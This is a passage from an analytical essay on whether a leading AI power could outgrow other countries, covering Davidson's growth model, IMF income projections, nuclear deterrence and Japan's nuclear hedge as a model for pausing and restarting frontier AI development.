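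Davidson thinks the United States might reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. China could also pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge expansion of industry. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

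A bloc with a bare majority would pull ahead very slowly, though. If one bloc began with 51 percent of world output and the other with 49 percent, Davidson's equation implies that the larger one would have to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99 percent. By then the smaller bloc would be 25 times as rich as when it started. Before that happened, growth could easily hit a physical limit, or the smaller bloc could win over a member of the larger one.

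No country can produce everything it needs, either. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that the break cuts output everywhere to a third. If the United States began with more than half of the world's output, it would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it might recover within months or even weeks. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms. But its share holds steady only if output falls equally everywhere. If the United States began with 60 percent and fell to a third of its former output while the others fell only to two-thirds, it would end up with about 43 percent, less than the others combined.

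Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to invent, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He points out that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI they can use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

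American companies would have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad, because most of the factories that could use it are there. Davidson imagines an American AI telling German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next ones there. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese rivals, and Americans would be poorer.

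Copying might still be too slow if only the leader had very capable AI. Suppose such AI made invention a hundred times faster in one country, while engineers elsewhere still needed six months to take apart a new product and learn to make it. The product would be far out of date by the time they finished. Followers could keep up only if they had good AI of their own or could rent the leader's to help them copy products, and a supplier could instruct its AI to refuse such work. A junior state's terms of access to the leader's AI would then largely determine whether it could catch up.

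Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, the 51 might choose not to start. He doubts that this fear would always stop them. A shared ideology might hold a bloc of democracies together, and a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away.

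He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States is unlikely to do this to fellow democracies unless a small group seizes power there. More likely, the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Japan would then be inside the favoured bloc and China outside it, so the two could have very different reasons to accept or refuse junior status.

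Even this kind of growth would level off eventually. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, the others could catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to claim resources they could no longer get. Davidson's example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that produced 90 percent of world output might capture 90 percent of the energy that doesn't. This is very speculative, but a temporary lead could also become permanent in more ordinary ways, such as by the leader buying the best mines and factories while it was ahead.

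### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Davidson's loop involves the whole economy and needs capable robots. A faster loop could begin inside AI companies, where models already help improve their successors. The evidence for this faster loop became much stronger in 2026.

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The share of research that Claude leads can also rise without the research getting faster.

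In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although the usual relationship between computing power and loss would have suggested a slowdown. AI systems doing research are a natural explanation, but more computing power, better data and new human ideas could all have contributed, and the record alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

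Together, these figures make a feedback loop more plausible than it was when Davidson wrote in August 2025. They don't show that gaps between countries are growing, because each describes only one American company. If DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were speeding up by the same amount, the American companies might not be pulling ahead. The same measurements from Chinese companies over the same months would help show whether the gap is growing.

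A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability, so it isn't enough to reassure a junior state. Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to four months behind on general benchmarks. If progress became seven times faster and the lag remained three months, a follower would be behind by as much progress as the leader used to make in 21 months. If AI also made copying seven times faster, the lag would shrink to about two weeks and the gap in ability would be the same as before. These numbers aren't a forecast, because loss is not a direct measure of ability.

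Computing power may decide whether an advantage levels off or keeps growing. Even when AI systems do the research, they still have to run experiments, and experiments need chips. A country with excellent open-weight models but few chips could have as many good ideas as the leader but test far fewer of them. American chip controls therefore probably do more to widen the gap as AI takes over more of the research.

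### Nuclear weapons against an AI leader

China could fall far behind in AI and still have hundreds of nuclear warheads. Whether they would protect it depends largely on whether they meet the conditions Waltz set for a deterrent force. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its owner must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and it must be impossible to launch a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz also assumed that nobody would make a breakthrough in missile defence.

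Minimum deterrence works only while each warhead has a reasonably high chance of surviving and reaching its target, and a rival with much better AI could lower that chance. The AI could search satellite images and underwater recordings for mobile launchers and submarines, guide interceptors against incoming missiles, or break into the computers that carry launch orders. If each warhead's chance fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 50 got through would fall from 99.5 percent to about 5 percent, and a country would need about 5,300 warheads to get back to 99.5 percent.

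The attacker would still have to be sure the strike would work, which Waltz thought was the decisive problem. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised it could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee 100 percent. If all of China's 620 warheads were ready to launch and each had a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, there would still be a 46 percent chance of losing at least one city. No sane president would risk that to win a trade dispute. An AI might greatly improve the odds, but nobody could fully test the plan beforehand, and a single mistake could kill millions of people.

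A single breakthrough could remove this protection if it disabled every weapon at once, for instance by blocking the order to fire. The weaker state could respond by adding missiles or decoys, or by setting up communications that don't depend on computers. Waltz suggested that a small nuclear power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies. Sensors and interceptors also take time to build, however quickly an AI designs them, so the weaker state would probably get some warning. But the warning could be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, or threaten war while the threat still worked.

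For now, a large and well-hidden nuclear force would probably still prevent an invasion by a country with much better AI. This is less clear against a superintelligence that had been improving weapons and sensors for several years.

Nuclear weapons would offer much less protection against the kind of dominance Davidson describes. Waltz thought that deterrence works best when a country defends what is unambiguously its own, and that nuclear threats are poor tools for blackmail. A threat to destroy Los Angeles because American firms were growing too fast, or because Washington had stopped selling AI, would be very hard to believe. North Korea has shown that a poor country can make itself dangerous to invade with a few dozen warheads, but the warheads have not made it rich or persuaded other countries to lift their sanctions.

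Japan would not have even this protection in a dispute with the United States, which owns its nuclear umbrella.

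## How far advanced AI could drive national incomes apart

Davidson's runaway growth is the extreme case, but ordinary growth can also drive national incomes far apart if a small difference in growth rates lasts long enough. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one grows by 4 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. After 20 years the faster one is 47 percent richer, since (1.04 ÷ 1.02)²⁰ is about 1.47. If the faster one grows by 10 percent a year instead, it is about 4.5 times as rich as the other.

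In both cases the slower country's own income rises by 49 percent, so it loses only relative to the faster country. A country suffers an absolute loss from AI only if it ends up poorer than it would have been without AI. Leicht's warnings are mostly about relative loss, and most published projections show every region gaining something.

### The gap that opened after 1800

Historians call the separation of national incomes during the industrial revolution the Great Divergence. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per head in 1990 dollars, adjusted for local prices:

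| Country | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | Change, 1820–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,706 | 3,190 | 4,921 | +188% |
| Japan | 669 | 737 | 1,387 | +107% |
| India | 533 | 533 | 673 | +26% |
| China | 600 | 530 | 552 | −8% |

British income per head was about three times India's in 1820 and seven times India's in 1913. It grew by only about 1.1 percent a year, less than one percentage point faster than India's, but the difference lasted for 93 years. Although Maddison's early figures for Asia are rough, few historians doubt that a large gap opened.

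Of these four countries, only China became poorer, and its civil wars, which killed tens of millions of people, may have done more damage than British machinery. India's average income rose a little even though cheap cloth from Lancashire put many of its spinners and weavers out of work.

A country can use a technology widely without owning it, as India did with railways. By 1900 India had one of the largest rail networks in the world. British investors had put up most of the money, usually with a guaranteed return of about 5 percent, and British factories supplied nearly all the locomotives. Japan also began with British engineers and a loan raised in London, but it was building its own locomotives by the 1890s. But Britain ruled India and could decide where Indian railways bought their locomotives, whereas a state with junior status in AI would still have its own government.

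### What the IMF's model predicts

The most detailed projection of how AI will affect different countries comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how much AI will raise each region's productivity over ten years, then put the results into a model of world trade and investment. In effect, they start with the American productivity gain and scale it for everyone else:

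gain = American gain × (readiness × exposure) ÷ (American readiness × American exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do, whether AI would help or replace them. It is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries, where many people farm or do other manual work. Readiness is an IMF score based on a country's digital infrastructure, skills, capacity for innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, Japan 0.73 and Nigeria 0.34. Access equals 1 if a country can get all the AI technology it wants.

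In the part of the economy that mostly can't be traded abroad, such as schools, hospitals and shops, exposure to AI is 0.67 in the United States, 0.56 in the group of advanced economies that includes Japan, and 0.47 in low-income countries. After allowing for readiness, Japan's group gets 79 percent of the American productivity gain in these services, and low-income countries get 32 percent.

The full model gives the following increases in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains. The last column shows how much further ahead the United States would be in the high case.

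| Region | High case | Low case | Extra American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | – |
| Other advanced economies, including Japan | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Emerging Asia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

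These differences are far smaller than those of the Great Divergence. The United States would gain less than 1 percent on Japan in a decade. China falls in the middle because so many of its workers are in manufacturing, where AI affects fewer jobs. But Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that better robots could help Chinese factories more than the job figures indicate.

They also tried a scenario in which restrictions on AI technology halve the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries other than China, while advanced economies keep full access. GDP gains in the restricted countries fell by about one percentage point, and the American gain was more than three times that of the low-income group. If restrictions also reduced Japan's GDP gain by a third, roughly the same proportion as in the poorer countries, the United States would still end the decade only about 2 percent further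 ahead of Japan.

In an alternative scenario where each poorer country was as ready as the best-prepared country in its group, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Exchange rates also slightly helped the countries behind the United States. AI made American services cheaper relative to other goods, and the dollar lost some value, so Americans' extra output bought a little less abroad.

On these figures, a country like Japan would lose little from junior status, but that result depends on AI being only modestly useful. Even in the high case, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth.

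### Why estimates of AI's effect differ so much

Cerutti and colleagues chose their two cases to reflect a dispute between economists. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate only 4.6 percent of tasks, and that doing so will cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use much the same method but get 6.8 percent. They assume that AI can affect 60 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable in half of those, and that it will cut their labour costs by 40 percent.

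*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, collects estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. For the United States after ten years, the lowest estimate is Acemoglu's, at 0.9 to 1.6 percent. The highest is 20 to 45 percent, from Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. That amounts to about 2 to 4 percentage points of extra growth a year. If the United States gained that much and another country gained nothing, their incomes would diverge at least as fast as those of the countries growing at 4 and 2 percent.

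An eight-point gap would require much closer to full automation. The White House mentions a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task, but it mostly leaves that possibility out of its analysis. Most of the estimates it collects are therefore of little use for judging the effects of the kind of AI that worries Leicht. The White House does consider whether AI could cause a "second Great Divergence". But it also describes American dominance in AI as the government's aim, so a country considering junior status can't assume that Washington would see a widening gap as a problem.

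A second group of BIS economists looked for effects that had already happened. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) compared the growth of 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. The more prepared a country was for AI, the faster its more exposed industries, such as finance and education, grew relative to its other industries. From this, they estimate that AI raised growth in the average advanced economy by 0.6 percentage points more than in the country that gained least. The figure for emerging economies was about a third lower.

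That leaves a gap of roughly 0.2 points a year, which would add up to about 4 percent over twenty years. Even this gap may not be due to AI. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and countries with good internet connections and skilled workers have other reasons to do well in finance and education. The study controls for factors such as the number of robots in each industry, but a single year of data isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from other changes after the pandemic.

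### Arriving late

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried than the IMF's numbers would suggest. Its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after fifty years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). The UNDP report he was presenting, *The Next Great Divergence*, notes that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years and that nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. But in some rich countries two in three people use it, compared with about one in twenty in many poor ones.

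The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries and found that technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. But the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use a technology once it has arrived has grown. A farmer in Mali can open a chatbot on the day it comes out, but automating a warehouse takes reliable electricity, machinery and credit.

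A constant delay can widen the gap in income, just as it can in ability. Suppose AI raises the leading country's annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, by half a percentage point each year, and a follower goes through the same change five years later. The leader is 8 percent richer than the follower after five years, 21 percent richer after ten and 46 percent richer after 21. Both countries are then growing by 10 percent a year, so the percentage gap stops widening. If the follower had never adopted AI and kept growing by 2 percent, the leader would be 2.8 times as rich after 21 years, and the gap would still be widening.

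If Japanese companies started using AI four months after American ones, roughly the lag of the best open-weight models, Japan would end up only about 2.5 percent behind in this example. The danger for Japan is therefore that its companies will take years to use the AI available to them, or that someone will block their access to it. An NPT-style AI bargain could make the second problem much worse, or solve it if the promised access were good enough.

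Faster adoption everywhere might not equalise incomes. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes two five-year scenarios that the IMF explored with outside experts. In one, regulation, power shortages and slow-moving organisations hold AI back. In the other, AI spreads quickly through services and industry. Advanced economies are better placed to gain in both scenarios.

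### Using AI and owning it

Cerutti and colleagues' model has no foreign ownership, so the profits from a country's machines stay in that country. Their projection is therefore mainly an estimate of how well countries adopt AI. Even if a country adopts AI very well, much of the new income could go to foreign shareholders.

Suppose a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. Foreigners own a tenth of the capital, so the country's people receive 96. AI then doubles output to 200, but machines now do most of the work, so workers receive only 40 and owners receive 160. If foreigners now own half of the capital, they receive 80 of that, and the country's people receive 120. GDP has risen by 100 percent and national income by 25 percent, while wages have fallen by a third.

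The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. The White House estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. Fees paid to foreign AI suppliers would come on top of the lost profits. But if people remain essential in most jobs, wages will stay a large share of income and ownership will matter much less.

A country can also own part of the AI industry without building AI itself. Japan's public pension fund keeps about a quarter of its money in foreign stocks, including those of large American technology companies. If those companies take a growing share of the world's income, Japanese pensioners will receive some of it. Poor countries have few such savings, and even for Japan, the stocks provide income but no control over the models.

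Poor countries could lose something more basic, the chance to start growing by making simple goods more cheaply than richer countries can, as South Korea and Taiwan did. Suppose a sewing worker costs $30,000 a year in Osaka and $2,000 in Dhaka, and a robot that does the same work costs $10,000 a year. The factory in Osaka uses the robot, but shirts are still cheaper to make in Dhaka. Once the robot costs $1,500, Dhaka's low wages are no longer an advantage, and a clothing company may prefer a factory close to its customers. Bangladesh would then lose its export industry and the usual way of earning the money for better machines.

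The IMF's projections treat a low-wage country's small exposure to AI as a reason it will gain less. They mostly leave out the risk that robots elsewhere could take away work it already has. A 2022 paper by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, which Cerutti and colleagues and the White House both cite, includes that risk. In its model, firms in the rich region have more reason to replace workers with robots because wages are higher there. Investors move money to the rich region to pay for the robots, leaving less for the poor one. If robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the goods the poor region exports also become cheaper, and its GDP can fall in absolute terms.

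Alonso and colleagues estimate that American GDP would rise by 4.7 to 19.5 percent in the long run, with the largest gain under the same assumption, that AI mostly replaces unskilled labour. So far, though, language models have been much better at office work than at sewing. If robots stay expensive, Bangladesh could keep its factories and also get cheap software, accounting and medical advice.

Unlike Bangladesh, Japan ranks close to the United States in readiness, already has high wages, and makes industrial robots. Junior status is therefore unlikely to make Japan poorer in absolute terms, as long as it can use good AI. Its income is more likely to fall relative to that of the United States, mainly because Americans own so much of the technology.

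### What 2026 has overtaken

IMF economists have moved towards the optimistic end of their earlier projections. In October 2026 the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That compounds to about 5 percent over ten years, compared with nearly 4 percent in the high case of April 2025. The new estimate still falls within the range of 0.1 to 0.8 points she gave a year earlier (News First, *AI surge could widen global inequality warns IMF chief*, 2025).

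Some assumptions behind the lower estimates look out of date. Acemoglu assumed automation would be profitable for fewer than a quarter of the tasks AI could affect. But Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent, which should make many more tasks worth automating. The White House chapter, written early in 2026, describes AI agents that could not carry out substantial projects alone. The longest software tasks in its chart would take a person less than six hours, and the models completed such tasks only half the time. By December, agents often finished work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

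The White House also argues that spending on AI has already made the lowest estimates look wrong, since AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever does anything useful with the chips. Acemoglu's estimate is mainly about whether AI will make people more productive once they have it.

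Economic growth has not risen sharply. In October the IMF forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, and the euro area by 1.1 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027. Large gains could still come later, as they did with electricity, but economists who expect small effects have not yet been proved wrong.

National economies diverged sharply in 2026. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reported that the number of countries that together produce 95 percent of the world's growth had fallen from 54 in the IMF's April report to 32 in October. Not all of this can be attributed to AI, because war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil prices had risen by about 41 percent, and several Gulf economies were shrinking by double digits. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported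 that the strongest economies had both limited exposure to the energy shock and close ties to the AI hardware industry.

Many of those economies have no leading AI model of their own. *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Georgieva named Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India, along with China, among the countries benefiting from the AI boom, and said it was bypassing most others. Japan is earning money from the boom by supplying equipment that others need to build data centres. Those earnings depend on American and Chinese companies continuing to buy, and could fall well before Japan has learned to use AI productively in the rest of its economy.

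## Whether a state that stops can start again

Japan might accept a few years of weakness in AI if it knew it could return to the frontier later. It has kept a similar option on nuclear weapons for more than half a century. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gave most of the credit to the United States, which had encouraged other countries to hold back. But some countries had stopped short of a bomb while keeping the means to make one. Levite called this nuclear hedging, and Japan was his clearest example. By his definition, a hedging state can build a weapon within several weeks to a few years.

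### Japan's nuclear hedge

In 1968 the Japanese cabinet's research office had a group of experts secretly study whether Japan could build its own nuclear force. The group added a report on strategy and diplomacy in January 1970. According to Samuels and Schoff in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, the government's internal studies favoured relying on American protection. One of the experts later recalled that most of the group had personally opposed a Japanese bomb. Even so, foreign ministry officials wrote in 1969 that Japan would keep "the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the NPT.

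That potential comes from making reactor fuel. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Used fuel contains plutonium, which can go back into a reactor or into a weapon once a reprocessing plant has separated it. In 2013, when Samuels and Schoff were writing, Japan was the only country without nuclear weapons that had all these abilities. At the end of 2011 it owned 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium, with 9.3 tonnes in Japan and the rest in France and Britain. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone could have supplied more than 1,100 bombs.

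Estimates of how long Japan would need to build nuclear weapons range from six months or less to at least ten years, partly because some analysts mean a single bomb and others mean a force that could survive an attack. A secret government study in 2006 estimated that Japan would need three to five years just to begin trial production of a small warhead. Japan had solid-fuel rockets and scientists who understood shock waves and shaped explosives, but no warhead design, test site or nuclear command system.

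Japanese officials have used this ability mainly to influence their own ally. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, thought nuclear weapons would have little military use for such a small, crowded country. He still wanted Japan to be able to develop them at any time, because the United States would then worry about proliferation and want to keep its promise to defend Japan. Samuels and Schoff describe a pattern that fits Kubo's idea. When Japan's surroundings become more dangerous, its politicians remind Washington that they have other options, and American leaders renew the guarantee, as Condoleezza Rice did in Tokyo after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

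Scholars disagree about how deliberate Japan's latency is. IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, thinks Japan cultivates it and uses it for diplomatic leverage. The political scientist Llewelyn Hughes rejects the word "hedging", although he agrees Japan could overcome the formal barriers to a bomb. Japan also had a commercial reason to make its own fuel, since it imports most of its energy. A country can evidently acquire latency as a by-product of a civilian industry, and the NPT let Japan keep that industry.

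### What latency buys and what it risks

In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) uses this threat to explain how a country might deter an attack with a bomb it has not built. The attacker may fear that the country will build a bomb in response, or will go on to use it, or may suspect that the country already has one.

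Fuhrmann thinks latency can make a country safer, but only if the country overcomes serious obstacles. One is that its threat to build a bomb has to come with a believable promise not to build one if it is left alone. If Yugoslavia's neighbours had expected it to build a bomb however they behaved, they would have had less reason to leave it alone. According to New Books Network's summary of Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), a country therefore needs enough bomb-making ability to make the threat credible, but not so much that nobody believes its promise of restraint. Volpe puts the best position at about the point where a country can produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

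In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann uses statistics and case studies to show that nuclear latency strengthens deterrence but also triggers conflicts and arms races. NSI's summary of his findings (2025) adds that adversaries tend to adopt friendlier policies towards latent states that hold back from pursuing a bomb. States that pursue one face lasting opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

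Allies that have been hedging may also start building nuclear weapons. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that allies begin to doubt American protection when they expect large troop withdrawals. Like Miller, he finds that Washington can prevent interest in nuclear weapons more easily than it can end it. Japan's nuclear option is still discussed. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, see the United States on the verge of a new debate about its grand strategy, which could affect how far nuclear weapons spread.

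### A target that moves

If Japan decided to build a bomb in 2030, it would be trying to repeat what American scientists first did in 1945. A simple bomb would still destroy a city, however much American warheads had improved. But if Japan stopped developing frontier AI and later restarted, the technology would have improved in the meantime and would keep improving while Japan caught up.

Suppose a state stops for *T* years while the leader carries on. When it restarts, it can copy the leader's progress in a fraction *c* of the time the leader took. If *c* is 0.25, for example, it copies a year's progress in three months. Let *x* be the number of years it needs to catch up. By then the leader will have made *T* + *x* years of progress since the pause began, and copying all of it will have taken the follower *c*(*T* + *x*) years. Therefore:

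*x* = *c*(*T* + *x*), which gives *x* = *cT* / (1 − *c*)

The table shows the result for a three-year pause. In the last column, the leader stops improving on the day the follower restarts, so the follower has a fixed target, as it would with nuclear weapons.

| Fraction of the leader's time (*c*) | Years to catch up with a moving leader | Years to reach a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
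| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 1 | never | 3 |

A government that misjudged *c* slightly could be badly wrong about how long its return would take. If it expected *c* to be 0.75 and the true value was 0.9, its return would take 18 years longer than planned.

In practice *c* would probably start low and rise. A state three years behind could read published research, avoid other people's failed experiments and begin with a recent open-weight model, which might close most of the gap on the first day. The last few months of the gap would be harder to close because the leader would not yet have revealed how its newest models worked. Open-weight developers have likewise stayed within months of the frontier without overtaking it. Getting close again may be fairly quick, as long as somebody keeps releasing strong open-weight models.

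The leader could also speed up. If it doubled its pace on the day the follower restarted, and copying got no faster, a follower with a *c* of 0.25 would need 18 months to catch up instead of a year. One with a *c* of 0.5 would never catch up. Leicht has a similar worry, that the leading companies could keep their best coding agents for their own research.

### What an AI hedge could consist of

Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, but they lose their value much faster. If the leader's computing power doubled every year, a stock of chips that matched it at the start of a three-year pause would provide only an eighth of the leader's computing power by the end.

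Few countries have anything like such a stock. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, estimate that at the start of 2026 Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips in operation, against 1.4 million in the United States. They expect Europe to reach around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to a sixth, but the shortfall would grow from 1.3 million chips to more than 16 million. Belfield's chip agreement would let a compliant country keep such a stock, while MIRI's draft would put it under inspection and make a departing state give it up.

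Data centres last longer, since new chips can go into an old building with a good power supply. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that already had one running foreign models would save much of that time. Like a reprocessing plant, it would have an everyday civilian use, so most AI agreements would probably allow it. But inspectors might insist on cables too slow for large training runs. The European think tank interface notes that Europe has only one leading AI laboratory, Mistral, and considers Europe unlikely to fill its planned "gigafactories" with frontier training.

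A restart also needs people who know how to train models. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who have moved to California, so it is a better guide to whom governments might persuade to return than to whom they already have. Leicht favors hiring from American laboratories because recruits bring recent methods, but he expects this to work less well as companies compartmentalize their secrets and give more of the work to AI agents. If a treaty banned only large training runs, a junior state's experts could stay in practice on smaller models, but MIRI's draft would also restrict much of their research.

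Open-weight models that a ministry has already downloaded are the hardest part of a hedge to take away. The ministry could use one as a coding agent and as the starting point for a new model. But a ban on future releases would still weaken the hedge, because the ministry's copy would become more outdated each year.

Distributed training would let countries combine smaller stocks of chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines it as training in which a central organisation coordinates chips at distant sites. Companies usually put thousands of chips close together and connect them with very fast cables, because the chips exchange results after each small step of training. Some newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so the sites exchange much less data.

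Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think distributed training would help Europe with electricity, because power companies are more willing to supply several modest sites than a single enormous one. It would also let more countries share the benefits of hosting. However, it adds no chips, and nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. A treaty could ban large distributed training runs, but it couldn't ban the knowledge of how to do them. A government could use the same methods to cheat, so inspectors would have to watch many small sites.

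Even a state with all these assets might get less bargaining power from them than Japan got from its plutonium. A first Japanese bomb would have mattered to Washington immediately, whereas a first Japanese frontier model would take years and a great many American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. By Volpe's reasoning, a junior state in AI could easily convince others that it would hold back, but it would have trouble convincing them that it could build a frontier model if it chose to.

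### Building frontier models together

Leicht proposes a four-year, $500 billion joint programme to address the shortage of chips and money. He stresses that the figures behind it are educated guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | 80 |
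| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht has in mind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each of which does at least twice the work of an H100. Three million of them would provide about twice the computing power that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect all of Europe to have in 2030. If Washington blocked the sale, the coalition would threaten to withhold the machines and materials needed to make Nvidia's chips. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby for the project.

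The European Union, Canada and Australia would probably have to begin without Britain, Japan and South Korea, which still expect to do better by dealing with Washington directly. Members would pay most of their share at the start and could not take it back, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would agree to these terms.

He thinks the coalition could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well. If its best models were a year behind at launch, catching up in two years would imply a *c* of two-thirds. At that rate, a three-year pause would take six years to make up, so even a project on this scale might not let a country catch up if it had waited too long.

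Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower" that always stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that second-best models would not help if the newest ones are decisive and Washington restricts them, and that importing the newest models is cheaper if Washington does not. This is a good argument against a fast follower as a substitute for the frontier, but a weaker one against a fast follower as a hedge. A laboratory that trained second-best models would keep a team in practice, which would make a later attempt at the frontier easier.

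Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose starting with a few countries, which would pool chips, energy, researchers and data, then admit others as their institutions matured. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon electricity and research talent while a partner supplied more computing power. Members would have guaranteed access to the models and a say in how developers trained and tested them. The proposal draws on the same blueprint, which the two helped to write and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) published.

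The blueprint and Leicht disagree about cost. The Paris Peace Forum's summary describes frontier training as still affordable for a coordinated group, citing more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and the cheap, nearly frontier models of DeepSeek and Mistral. Leicht's budget is about twenty times the blueprint's. It includes $80 billion for political support, but the chips and data centres alone would cost more than ten times the blueprint's figure. He considers the published costs of Chinese models wildly misleading because they cover only the final training run and leave out the earlier experiments and the AI agents that researchers now use.

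Public AI (2025) calls its plan for a joint laboratory an "Airbus for AI". Brookings explains why Airbus is hard to imitate. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Under Brookings' own plan, modular sovereignty, members would give up on matching the frontier and concentrate on robotics, industry and public infrastructure. They would keep reserves of advanced chips, maintain open-weight models in case they lost access to better ones, and build their first joint project around Japan's Noetra. This is the closest of the proposals to Japan's nuclear hedge, because hospitals, railways and factories would give engineers a reason to keep up their skills.

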